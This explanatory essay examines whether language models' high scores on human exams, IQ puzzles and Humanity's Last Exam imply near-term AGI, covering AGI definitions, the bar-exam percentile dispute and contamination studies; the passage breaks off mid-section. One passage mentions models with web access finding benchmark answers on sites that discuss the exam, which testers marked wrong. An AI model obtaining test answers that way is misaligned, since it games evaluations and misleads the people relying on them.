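# Whether language models' success on human exams and IQ tests implies near-term artificial general intelligence

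## The test results and the argument drawn from them

Language models are computer programs that produce text. Since 2023 they have earned high marks on many exams written for people, including the SAT, the US bar exam and IQ-style puzzles. Some observers infer from these marks that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a few years away or already here. AGI roughly means an AI system that can do, or learn to do, nearly the full range of mental tasks that people can. The inference has several steps, and people who argue about it often dispute different steps or use different meanings of AGI.

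### What a language model does in an exam

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, they run a very large amount of text through the model in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In post-training, developers train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems. They use ratings from people who compare its answers and, in more recent models, large sets of problems with checkable solutions, where the training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer.

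The model receives each exam question as text, sometimes with an image, and generates an answer one token at a time. A person or another program then marks the answer. The model can't consult reference material unless the tester connects it to a tool such as web search. Pre-training, the first stage of training, can produce exam skill alone or almost alone. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that on multiple-choice exam questions, the version of GPT-4 that had only been pre-trained did as well on average as the finished model. That result is for a 2023 model, and training on problems with checkable answers, which became common later, raised scores, particularly in mathematics.

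The SAT is a test that American universities use in admissions. It has a reading and writing section and a mathematics section, each scored from 200 to 800, and most questions are multiple choice. Results usually come with a percentile, the share of test-takers who scored lower.

An IQ test is a set of short tasks, such as completing a pattern of shapes, defining words or repeating a string of digits backwards. The publisher gives the test to a large sample of people, then converts raw marks to a scale on which the average person scores 100 and one standard deviation is 15 points. A score of 130 is therefore two standard deviations above the average, higher than about 98% of people. Because an IQ score is a position in a human population and has no meaning apart from one, it is an odd measure to apply to a computer program. People still give IQ scores to language models, and the website Tracking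 AI, for example, posts them for the leading models.

### Four definitions of AGI

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, traces one definition of AGI to a 1997 discussion of international security. Four newer definitions matter most for the argument from exams, and one system could satisfy some of them but not others.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Autonomous" rules out a system that needs a person to steer each step, and "most economically valuable work", taken literally, includes a good deal of physical labour. Because the definition is about jobs, an exam result is relevant to it only with a further claim about how exam performance relates to work.

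ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation that sets puzzles for AI systems, defines AGI as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills outside the data its developers trained it on. The idea comes from the foundation's co-founder François Chollet, who argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor guide to intelligence, because a developer can achieve almost any level of skill with enough training data. Chollet instead measures how efficiently a system gains skill over a range of tasks, given what it had built in at the start, how much experience it then received, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. If two students get the same mark in an exam, one after a weekend's study and the other after ten years of past papers, the first has learned more efficiently. On this view, we can infer almost nothing about intelligence from a high exam score without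 knowing what went into producing it.

A third definition takes an educated person as the yardstick. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use the term for an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". To make that measurable they turn to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists drew up from about a century of test results by looking at which tests the same people tend to do well on. From it they take ten abilities:

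- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing new long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories, without making things up
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed at simple mental tasks

Each ability contributes up to 10% to a total, and 100% is AGI. The same paper puts GPT-4 at 27% and its 2025 successor GPT-5 at 57%. Because the abilities are weighted equally, excellent mathematics cannot make up for an inability to remember earlier conversations. The SAT, which tests reading, writing and mathematics, therefore covers abilities worth at most about a fifth of the total. Hendrycks and colleagues state that their score excludes physical skills and specialised professional know-how, and they do not offer it as a direct predictor of automation. They want to measure human-level AI, which they distinguish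 from "economy-level AI". The latter is nearer to what OpenAI's charter describes.

In a 2023 paper, researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed five levels of AGI rather than a single threshold. The levels are Emerging (about as good as an unskilled person), Competent (at least the median skilled adult), Expert (the 90th percentile), Virtuoso (the 99th) and Superhuman (better than everyone). A separate scale records whether the system reaches that level on one narrow task or across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. An exam percentile does not translate directly into one of these levels, because the 88th percentile on a law school admissions test is a position among applicants on one test, while the levels refer to skilled adults on many kinds of task.

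Many other definitions of AGI are in use. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asks whether an AI is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do on a computer, and calls Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI by that measure.

### From GPT-4 to the gold medal

The current argument began with a table of exam results that OpenAI published in March 2023 with its model GPT-4. OpenAI took the exams from publicly available materials and simulated the real conditions and scoring, using different prompt styles for multiple-choice and written questions. It did not train GPT-4 specifically for these exams. A minority of the questions had appeared in GPT-4's training data, so OpenAI also ran each exam without them and reported the lower of the two scores. The table below compares a selection of GPT-4's results with those of the previous model, GPT-3.5. The percentiles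 are OpenAI's estimates.

| Exam | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SAT reading and writing | 710 of 800 (93rd) | 670 of 800 (87th) |
| SAT mathematics | 700 of 800 (89th) | 590 of 800 (70th) |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 163 (88th) | 149 (40th) |
| Uniform Bar Exam (law licensing) | 298 of 400 (90th) | 213 of 400 (10th) |
| GRE verbal (graduate admission) | 169 of 170 (99th) | 154 of 170 (63rd) |
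| GRE quantitative | 163 of 170 (80th) | 147 of 170 (25th) |
| GRE writing | 4 of 6 (54th) | 4 of 6 (54th) |
| AP Calculus BC | 4 of 5 (43rd–59th) | 1 of 5 (0–7th) |
| AP English Language | 2 of 5 (14th–44th) | 2 of 5 (14th–44th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 30 of 150 (6th–12th) | 36 of 150 (10th–19th) |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | rating 392 (below 5th) | rating 260 (below 5th) |

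The bar exam drew the most attention. In a single model generation, scores went from the bottom tenth of test-takers to the top tenth. The second figure is disputed because, as *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) explains, the comparison group included many people who were retaking the exam after failing it. Scores on AP exams, which American high school students take at the end of college-level courses, show a similar rise. GPT-4 got the top grade in nine of the fifteen AP subjects that OpenAI tried.

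GPT-4 did less well on other tests. It scored no better than its predecessor on either English paper or the GRE essay. In contest mathematics, it did slightly worse than its predecessor on the AMC 10, and worse on that test than on the AMC 12, which is meant for older pupils. OpenAI had to extrapolate the percentiles for both contests and warned that they were uncertain. GPT-4 solved three of 45 hard programming puzzles from the practice site Leetcode. OpenAI drew a modest conclusion from its results. The abstract that reports the bar exam result also describes GPT-4 as "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios", and the report lists the model's failure to learn from experience among its limitations.

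In early tests, GPT-4 did worse on exams from outside the United States. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) brought together tests of GPT-4 on the gaokao, China's university entrance exam, and on questions from the Joint Entrance Examination (JEE) Advanced, which selects students for India's leading engineering institutes. GPT-4 got very low marks in every gaokao subject except English, and its total was far below the average candidate's. It solved barely 20% of the JEE mathematics questions. *Brain in a Vat* connects the difference to training material, because GPT-4 did best on English-language tests and others with plenty of sources on the internet.

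These results do not describe current models. In 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, reported gaokao marks for its Seed 1.6 model that were high enough for admission to a leading Chinese university. That July, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score in a contest much harder than either entrance exam. Any argument against AGI that relied on GPT-4's weakness in contest mathematics was therefore out of date within about two years.

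The SAT stopped being useful for comparing models sooner than that. In 2024, *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* reported that GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, scored 90.91% in reading and writing and 87.04% in mathematics on an official practice test. The paper compares these with 88.75% and 87.50% for GPT-4, but the two sets of figures measure different things. GPT-4's are its scaled scores divided by 800 (710 divided by 800 is 0.8875), while GPT-4o's correspond to shares of questions answered correctly, 60 of 66 and 47 of 54. A gap of a point or two between them therefore doesn't show which model did better. Still, both models missed only a small part of the test. Researchers call this saturation, when leading models score so near the maximum that a test no longer separates them.

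Exams became saturated at different times. The verbal part of the GRE was almost saturated in March 2023, with a score of 169 out of 170, while contest mathematics took longer. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, now lists several well-known tests as "legacy" evaluations. They include the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school pupils; MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a multiple-choice test covering academic and professional subjects; and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to answer with a web search. Some tests are on the list because a revised version replaced them, so "legacy" does not always mean saturated. But the company's main index now has nine components, none of which is a school, admissions or licensing exam.

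### Humanity's Last Exam

As models got close to the maximum score on existing tests, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, designed Humanity's Last Exam so that models would not quickly reach the maximum on it too. Nearly 1,000 people contributed questions, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries. The two organizations awarded $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and 14% depend on a diagram or figure.

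The published set has 2,500 questions. *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) gives examples that include translating Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone and counting the paired tendons supported by a particular small bone in a hummingbird. Each question must have a definite answer that a marker can easily verify but a quick internet search will not find.

When the exam came out, the best model tested was OpenAI's o1, which scored 8.3%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported 26.6% for OpenAI's deep research, which searches for information and works on a question for up to half an hour. On 12 February 2026, the highest score was 48.4%, from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The exam's creators had written at the outset that models might plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. Progress was a little slower than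 that, but still very fast.

Later scores need a qualification, because developers report one with tools and one without. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page on Anthropic's testing, reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools, when it had to rely on what it had learned in training, and 64.7% when it could search the web, open pages and run code. For the second score, Anthropic blocked known sites that discuss the exam's questions. It also had another model read the transcripts, and it marked an answer wrong if the transcript showed that Claude had found it on such a site.

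Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest scores in this sequence, 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with them, according to Anthropic's own table as reported by Vellum, a software company. The comparison has no score for OpenAI's competing Sol model, and Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. The scores with tools now differ little. Fable 5.1 is 0.3 points above Mythos Preview, and three of Anthropic's models are within 1.4 points of one another. That could mean that the remaining questions are very hard. It could also mean that some of the official answers are wrong, in which case no model will reach 100%. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the exam in its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 of the exam's questions, half testing knowledge and half reasoning. The new set makes up a tenth of the index, while coding, scientific work at a computer and office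 tasks make up three quarters.

Live Science reports that human experts score around 90% on the exam, but each only in their own field, so that figure is not directly comparable with the model's 65% on the whole exam. A specialist still beats the model in their own subject but could not come near 65% overall, because hardly anyone both reads Palmyrene and knows hummingbird anatomy. If AGI meant breadth of academic knowledge, models would have surpassed every living person some time ago.

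The test's creators write, in a passage that Riemer and Peter quote, that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions with verifiable answers but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence".

### The argument in six steps

Others have been less careful. Fortune opened its report on the 26.6% score by suggesting that AI was perhaps more than a quarter of the way to surpassing all human knowledge, which treats the share of questions answered correctly as a measure of progress towards that goal. A Live Science headline suggested that a top score on the exam might point to the first signs of AGI. Sandle (2026), in *AI has passed the test but not the exam*, describes a general temptation to see an AI system beating the human baseline on an established test as a sign that machines are approaching human-level cognition.

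Few people write out the full argument from exam marks to near-term AGI. It seems to need at least the following premises.

1. The score is sound. The tester marked the answers by the rules that apply to people, reported a typical result and not the best of many attempts, and compared it with a suitable group of test-takers.
2. The score reflects ability and not recall. The model worked the answers out, and would have done about as well on new questions of the same kind. A model that had met the paper during training could get full marks without this being true.
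3. The ability is the one the test measures in people. When a person completes a difficult pattern of shapes, psychologists take it as evidence of a capacity for reasoning that shows up elsewhere too. A program might complete the same pattern by some other route, and then the mark would not carry that meaning.
4. The ability carries over to practical work. Someone who passes the bar exam is usually ready to start learning the job of a lawyer. The argument needs something similar to hold for a model that passes.
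5. The ability is general. It extends past the kinds of task that exams contain, to things like remembering what happened last week, making sense of a cluttered room on video, or picking up an unfamiliar skill.
6. The remaining gap will close soon. Whatever present models still lack, developers will supply it within a few years.

Someone who believes that AGI has already arrived can leave out step 6 but must accept step 5 without reservation. How much the argument depends on each step also varies with the definition of AGI. Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, it depends almost entirely on step 4, because that definition is about work. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, it hardly depends on step 4 and depends mostly on step 5, since seven of their ten abilities lie outside knowledge, language and mathematics. For ARC Prize, the most important step is a stronger version of step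 2, which requires both that the questions were new to the model and that it did not need an enormous number of similar ones to learn how to answer them.

Doubts about the individual steps also compound. If a reader is 80% confident in each of the six steps, given that the earlier ones hold, their confidence that all six hold should be 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%. At 90% per step, it is about 53%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how an argument can be plausible at every step and still leave its conclusion uncertain.

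A failure at step 5 would damage the argument more than a failure at step 1 on a single exam. If testers marked one exam too generously, step 1 fails for that exam, but proponents can cite another of the dozens on which models do well. Step 5 fails for all of the exams if the models' ability does not extend beyond exam-like tasks, and a higher mark on a harder exam will not fix this.

A failed step does not show that AGI is far away. AGI could arrive soon even if one or more of the six steps is false, and the probability of that may be large. A model might have memorised much of the SAT and still be able to do a lawyer's work, which someone could find out by giving it that work. This more direct kind of evidence has been accumulating. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in prerelease testing the new models solved two open problems in the physics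 of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Whether these results bring AGI close is a separate and difficult question, which does not depend on exam results.

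## Whether the scores are sound and the questions new

A person who sits the bar exam gets a question booklet, a time limit and one attempt, but a language model's score depends on how researchers word the request, how many times they run the model and who marks the essays. Someone then has to choose a group of people to compare the score with, and in the bar exam case that choice mattered most.

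### How GPT-4 took the bar exam

OpenAI left the testing of GPT-4 on the bar exam to two law professors and two staff of Casetext, a legal AI company. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) describes their method. The Uniform Bar Exam lasts 12 hours and has 400 points. Half of the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions. Another 120 come from six essay questions, and the remaining 80 from two performance tests, in which candidates use supplied materials to write a document such as a legal memo. States set their own pass marks, from 260 to 273.

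The team made small changes to the written questions. They split each essay question into its parts and lightly reworded each part as a full sentence, because GPT-4 gave more detailed answers when it received one part at a time. A human candidate gets the whole question at once and has to divide the time between its parts. On the performance tests, the team also moved the instructions after the source documents.

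Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, measured how much the prompt, or the wording of the request, can affect the score. GPT-4 got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right when it was simply told to answer them, and 79.5% when given a detailed prompt that included sample questions and explained answers. Among people taking the exam for the first time, those scores are at about the 64th and 87th percentiles. It isn't obvious which is fairer. Most human candidates have taken a preparation course, which is a reason to allow the sample questions, but a member of the public who asks a chatbot about the law won't supply any.

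A model can also take an exam as often as the tester likes, and its answers vary because it usually picks each token partly at random. Katz and colleagues ran the multiple-choice questions three times for each combination of prompt and settings and reported the average, 75.7%. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, on an older model, led with the best combination's score of 50.3%, although the averages were between 42% and 46%. GPT-4's average holds up well. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test 50 times and got 75.6%.

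The essay marks are less certain. Two team members, a law professor and an attorney, read GPT-4's answers, compared them with sample answers from state bars, and agreed on marks out of six. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 on both the essays and the performance tests, and most states treat a four as a pass. As a check, the team showed some of the answers to other lawyers, who gave marks at least as high.

Official graders, by contrast, are trained, follow a detailed point sheet for each question, and first mark 30 practice essays without knowing who wrote them, to check that they agree with one another. Katz and colleagues had no point sheet, and the two authors who did the marking did not mark blind. The sample answers are also an uncertain standard, because Maryland's examiners describe theirs as neither average nor necessarily perfect and don't reveal what marks those answers received.

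The conversion from marks to points adds some further doubt. Katz and colleagues give GPT-4 84 of 120 points for the essays and 56 of 80 for the performance tests, both the same proportion as a mark of 4.2 out of 6. In a real exam, the examiners scale the written marks to about the same average and spread as the multiple-choice scores. An average mark of 4.2 could therefore be worth more or less than a total of 140 points, depending on how well the human candidates wrote that July.

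GPT-4 scored 157 points on the multiple-choice section, which brought its total to 297 (OpenAI's report gives 298). Most states that use the exam pass candidates at 270 or below, so GPT-4 would have failed only if the written marks were badly wrong. Martínez accepts that it passed.

### Which test-takers GPT-4 beat

The National Conference of Bar Examiners writes the bar exam but does not publish percentiles. A footnote in the 2023 draft of Katz and colleagues' paper put GPT-4 close to the 90th percentile, based on a chart from a recent exam. OpenAI announced a score around "the top 10% of test takers". Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), a press release from Katz's university, gives the 90th percentile, while Bucerius Law School's *OpenAI and Bucerius Center collaborate on GPT-4 evaluation paper* puts the same result in the top 15%.

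The chart came from the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). Illinois, like other states, holds the exam in July and February, and many February candidates failed in July. In February 2021, for example, 426 people in Illinois were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. February candidates also score lower, with a median of about 264 points on the charts Martínez used, compared with 282 in July.

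Martínez estimated GPT-4's percentile against three other groups. The table sets these beside the February figures.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and performance tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time test-takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

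The July figures come from an Illinois chart. Martínez had no chart for first-time test-takers, so he assumed their scores follow a bell curve. He took their average multiple-choice score, 143.8, from official data. Because examiners scale the written part to match, he doubled this to get an average of 287.6 for the whole exam. He then worked out the spread from the share of first-time test-takers who pass in New York. GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points above the average, which puts it at the 62nd percentile.

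To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, he removed everyone who scored below 270. On his curve, that is about 30% of first-time candidates, calculated from his published figures. Of every 100 first-time candidates, 62 scored below GPT-4. Removing the 30 who failed leaves 32 of the remaining 70 below GPT-4, or a little over 45%. His paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile for this group, but his results table gives the 45th, which fits the calculation.

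Katz and Bommarito told Reuters that they stood by the 90th percentile and considered it conservative. They said they had discarded some high essay scores and had compared GPT-4 with people who took the exam before the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have set law students back. The discarded scores could matter if they were sound. The pre-pandemic comparison does little to defend the choice of February, because Martínez's July chart also predates the pandemic and puts GPT-4 at only the 68th percentile.

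Martínez has the stronger case, though his figures depend on the assumed bell curve and on essay marks he doubts. GPT-4 outscored nine in ten test-takers in an unusually weak group. Among people who had passed, it was about average overall and well below average in writing. None of this affects the finding that GPT-4 passed and that its predecessor would have failed badly, though how much a pass reveals about a model's ability to do legal work is a separate question.

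### How a puzzle score becomes an IQ

To convert a puzzle score into an IQ, the tester takes the number of correct answers, X, subtracts the average μ of the people in the publisher's sample, and divides by their standard deviation σ:

z = (X − μ) / σ

IQ = 100 + 15z

*IQ Progression of Large Language Models* (Jaš, 2025) uses this formula to place models on the human scale. An IQ of 136 gives a z of 2.4 (36 divided by 15), and on a bell curve about one person in 120 scores that high. An IQ of 116 gives a z of about 1.07, and about one person in seven scores that high. The comparison also assumes measurement invariance, meaning that the test relates to reasoning ability in the same way in models as in people.

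The website Tracking AI gives each model two tests. One is the public *IQ Test* from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs. The test has 35 visual puzzles and a 25-minute time limit. Each puzzle is a grid of nine boxes, one of them empty, and the test-taker picks one of six shapes to complete the pattern. Scores run from 85 to 145. Mensa Norway warns that the test is no substitute for a professional one, but describes it in *IQ testing* as a good indication of a person's IQ. The other test is a set of questions that Tracking AI keeps off the internet.

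Maxim Lott of Tracking AI described an early version of the procedure in *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024). When he showed GPT-4 the puzzles as images, it often misread them, sometimes even when its logic was correct, so he described each puzzle in words, precisely enough for a clever blind person to draw it. GPT-4 then averaged 13 correct answers out of 35 over two attempts, for an IQ of 85. Claude 3, which Anthropic released that week, was the first to score above 100.

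Random guessing on this test gives an "IQ" of 63.5. Each of the 35 puzzles has six options, so a guesser gets about 5.8 right, 7.2 fewer than GPT-4. Lott counted three IQ points for each puzzle at that end of the scale. A model that scores in the 60s may therefore have no ability at the task.

Putting the puzzles into words also makes them a different test. Someone who writes that a box contains two black triangles has already decided that number, colour and shape matter, which a person looking at the picture has to work out. In April 2025 the text version of OpenAI's o1 Pro scored 122 on the Mensa test and the version that looked at images scored 86, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. On the unpublished questions the scores were 107 and 97.

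The table below shows some of Tracking AI's published results.

| Date | Model | Mensa Norway test | Unpublished questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | GPT-4o | 95 | 64 |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | 106 | 97 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 136 | 116 |
| September 2025 | Highest score | about 140 | about 125 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | not given | 136 |

The September figures are from Jaš. The July figures are from a Taiwanese news report, ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), which also reports that GPT-5.6 scored the same when it worked from images. Claude 5 Fable came next with 130.

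CryptoSlate explains that each score averages the model's seven most recent attempts, and that Tracking AI published no margin of error. A margin would be useful on a test this short, since one more correct puzzle adds around three points. Scores above 145 are also a problem, because Mensa Norway's own scale stops there. In April 2026 CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reported a score of 150, which must come from some extension of the scale. Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) gave 145 for the image version of the same model. Jaš projected a score of 170 on the Mensa test by September 2026. The test cannot give that score, since only about one person in 650,000 would score that high and no one could calibrate 35 puzzles to identify that person.

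The difference between the columns is more informative than the top score. If the unpublished questions were simply harder, we would expect most models to lose a similar number of points, but GPT-4o lost 31, o3 lost 20 and Llama 4 Maverick lost nine. Jaš suspects that some models were trained on the Mensa puzzles, and points out that older models still rank well on the public test, while nearly all the top scores on the unpublished one belong to recent models.

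But the unpublished scores have risen too. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reports that o1 got 25 of the 35 Mensa puzzles right in 2024 and kept a clear lead over other models on questions Lott had just written. GPT-5.6 scored 136 on unpublished questions fifteen months after o3 scored 136 on public ones. If prior exposure explains all of o3's 20-point gap, it made models look a little over a year more advanced at these puzzles than they were.

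### How answers get into a model

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. If a question and its answer appear together on enough web pages, a model can learn to give the right answer without the reasoning the examiner meant to test. Old tests are especially at risk. PsyPost describes an experiment in which researchers gave 18 models an IQ test first published in 1996, so people had thirty years to post its questions online.

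Contamination is different from recalling facts. A law student who remembers the rules of evidence is using knowledge the bar exam is meant to test, and so is a model that recalls them. Martínez points out that the model still has an advantage, because so much legal text went into its training that it is in effect taking a closed-book exam with the books open. Contamination is a more serious problem, because a model that has memorized the exam question itself may do much worse when the same rule is tested in another way.

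Developers can look for contamination by searching the training data for runs of words that also appear in the test. They can then delete the matching text before training, or leave the affected questions out of the score. For Katz and colleagues, OpenAI searched GPT-4's training data for the bar exam questions and did not find them. But a word-for-word search can miss a translation, a paraphrase or a forum discussion that gives the answer without quoting the question. Some developers also search for passages with a similar meaning. Outsiders usually can't run either kind of search, because companies rarely release their training data.

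Outsiders can write new questions, since a model cannot have memorised a question that did not exist when its training data was collected. They can also alter old questions and see whether the score falls.

### New and altered questions

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes a new version of GSM8k, a popular test made up of school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. GSM8k has been public since 2021. One of its problems asks how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week. Zhang and colleagues, who worked at Scale AI, had people write similar problems without help from a language model. They checked the problems and kept 1,205, which they called GSM1k.

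If the new problems were harder, scores would fall even without contamination, so the researchers compared the two sets in several ways. People asked to pick out one new problem from among four old ones succeeded 21.83% of the time, while chance would give 20%. Other people had 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could, and solved an average of 4.07 old ones or 4.36 new ones. Two language models that predate GSM8k's publication did about equally well on both sets.

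Some newer models did worse on the new problems, by as much as 8%. Several families of models, including Microsoft's Phi and most of those from the French company Mistral, did so fairly consistently. Zhang and colleagues also measured how likely each model was to generate the text of the original problems. Models more likely to do so tended to lose more, as we would expect if they had memorised part of the test. The relationship was moderate (a squared rank correlation of 0.36), so memorisation probably wasn't the only cause.

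The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, lost little or nothing. Zhang and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that strong models had learned to do the arithmetic and no longer needed to remember the answers, though their developers may have been more careful to keep the test out of the training data. They point out that Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and that Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even the models that lost most could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6% but got more than half of GSM1k right.

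Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), most of them at Apple, altered the old problems instead. In *GSM-Symbolic*, they turned 100 GSM8k problems into templates in which a computer could change the names and numbers. They generated 50 versions from each template and gave them to 25 models. Every version of a problem required the same reasoning, but the scores varied. Google's Gemma2-9B, a small model, did more than 12% better on its best set of 100 problems than on its worst.

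For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the middle of the range for the altered ones. That looks like contamination, but the models all took the same 100 originals, so these are not 21 independent results. If the original numbers were slightly easier, every model would do better on them. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping the new numbers in similar ranges. GPT-4o's drop on the altered problems was negligible.

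Mirzadeh and colleagues got a much larger effect by adding a sentence that sounded relevant but wasn't. A problem about how much fruit someone picked might mention that a few pieces were smaller than usual, and some models would subtract those. Scores fell by up to 65%. They suspect that the models of 2024 were reproducing steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically. The result suggests that the models had a habit of using every number they were given, since almost every number in a school problem is there for a reason. But it isn't evidence that they had memorised the test. A student who can do arithmetic might make the same mistake after years of homework without useless numbers.

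Researchers have altered other kinds of question with similar results. Bedi and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice medical exam questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A model that understood the case should have chosen the new option, but every model they tested did worse. Scores fell less for models trained to reason at length before answering. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) used analogy puzzles about sequences of letters, then repeated them with the alphabet in a scrambled order. People still did well, but the GPT models of the time did much worse.

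These experiments show that a high score could be fragile, and that it was more fragile in small or older models. They are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which have had far more training in reasoning. The unpublished IQ questions are a more recent check, and the leading models now score about as high on them as o3 did on the public test. But the models may still have practised on many puzzles of the same type. CryptoSlate notes that Tracking AI accepts that a model may benefit from knowing the format.

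### Problems with no answer to memorise

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a harder test of whether models can do more than recall, because it sets new problems each year and asks for full proofs. The models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind that reached gold-medal scores in July 2025 therefore could not have been repeating published solutions.

*OpenAI’s gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, a blog post from the time, raises reasonable questions about the result. It points out that three former olympiad contestants had graded the proofs, rather than the official markers who grade human contestants, and that OpenAI had not explained how it trained the model. Neither point is evidence that the model had seen the answers. Google DeepMind's model got the same score from the olympiad's official markers.

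An olympiad problem has a solution that its author knows, and experienced contestants learn to recognise the usual tricks. An open research problem has neither advantage. In 2026, AI systems solved a number of mathematical problems that had been open for years. Anthropic's newest models also solved the two open problems in black hole physics. The models could not have memorised the answers to any of these problems unless someone had already published a solution that everyone overlooked. Formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is weaker evidence on this point, because mathematicians had published a proof in the 1990s and the model's task was to put it into a form that a computer could check.

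When a model solves an open problem, it is probably often combining methods that it has read about. Most mathematicians work this way too, and the model still has to find a combination that nobody had written down. A stronger reason for caution is that success on a research problem can take a great deal of computing and many failed attempts. Such success shows that a system can find a new proof, but not how reliably an ordinary chatbot will answer a new exam question. Measuring that reliability still requires exams with new questions, marked by the usual rules and with every attempt counted.

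Even so, it is now very hard to explain the leading models' exam results mainly by memorised answers. In school arithmetic, the best models of 2024 already did about as well on new questions as on old ones. Exposure to IQ-style puzzles may have added 20 points to o3's score, but later models reached the same level on questions that were not public. And a system that can prove new theorems should be able to solve SAT mathematics questions without having memorised the answers. Contamination is still a good reason to distrust a small difference between two models, or a high score from a small model on an old public test.

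ARC Prize is concerned with a stronger claim, that a model can learn a new kind of task from little experience, and the evidence for it is much weaker. A new olympiad problem is the same kind of task as earlier ones, and developers can train a model on thousands of those.

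## What the tests measure in people, and whether they measure it in a language model

When a person solves puzzles they have never seen, psychologists infer more than skill at puzzles, for example that the person will probably learn new material quickly. They can infer this because they have tested many thousands of people and compared the results with other things those people did. They have much less evidence of that kind about language models, so a model's success on the same puzzles is weaker evidence of abilities beyond solving puzzles.

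### How psychologists build the tests

People who do well on one task in an IQ test tend to do well on the rest, even when the tasks look unrelated. Someone with a large vocabulary, for instance, is more likely than average to be good at completing patterns of shapes. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general factor, which psychologists call g, accounts for this tendency.

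g is a statistical quantity. Psychologists start with a table of the correlations between tests. A correlation of 0 means that scores on one test are no guide to scores on another, and a correlation of 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together. Psychologists then look for one underlying variable that would produce the whole table. The correlation between a test and that variable is the test's g loading. If two tests have nothing in common except g, they should correlate at the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 should correlate at 0.48.

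In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) describes where g fits in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the hierarchy of abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues use to define AGI. Narrow tasks, such as continuing a series of numbers, are at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning are above them, and g is at the top. Psychologists still disagree about whether g is a real thing in the mind or brain, but most accept that it describes the correlations between test scores well.

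Test publishers also use people's results to choose individual questions. They try out each candidate question on a sample of people and fit a curve to the results, a method known as item response theory. A common version of the curve is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

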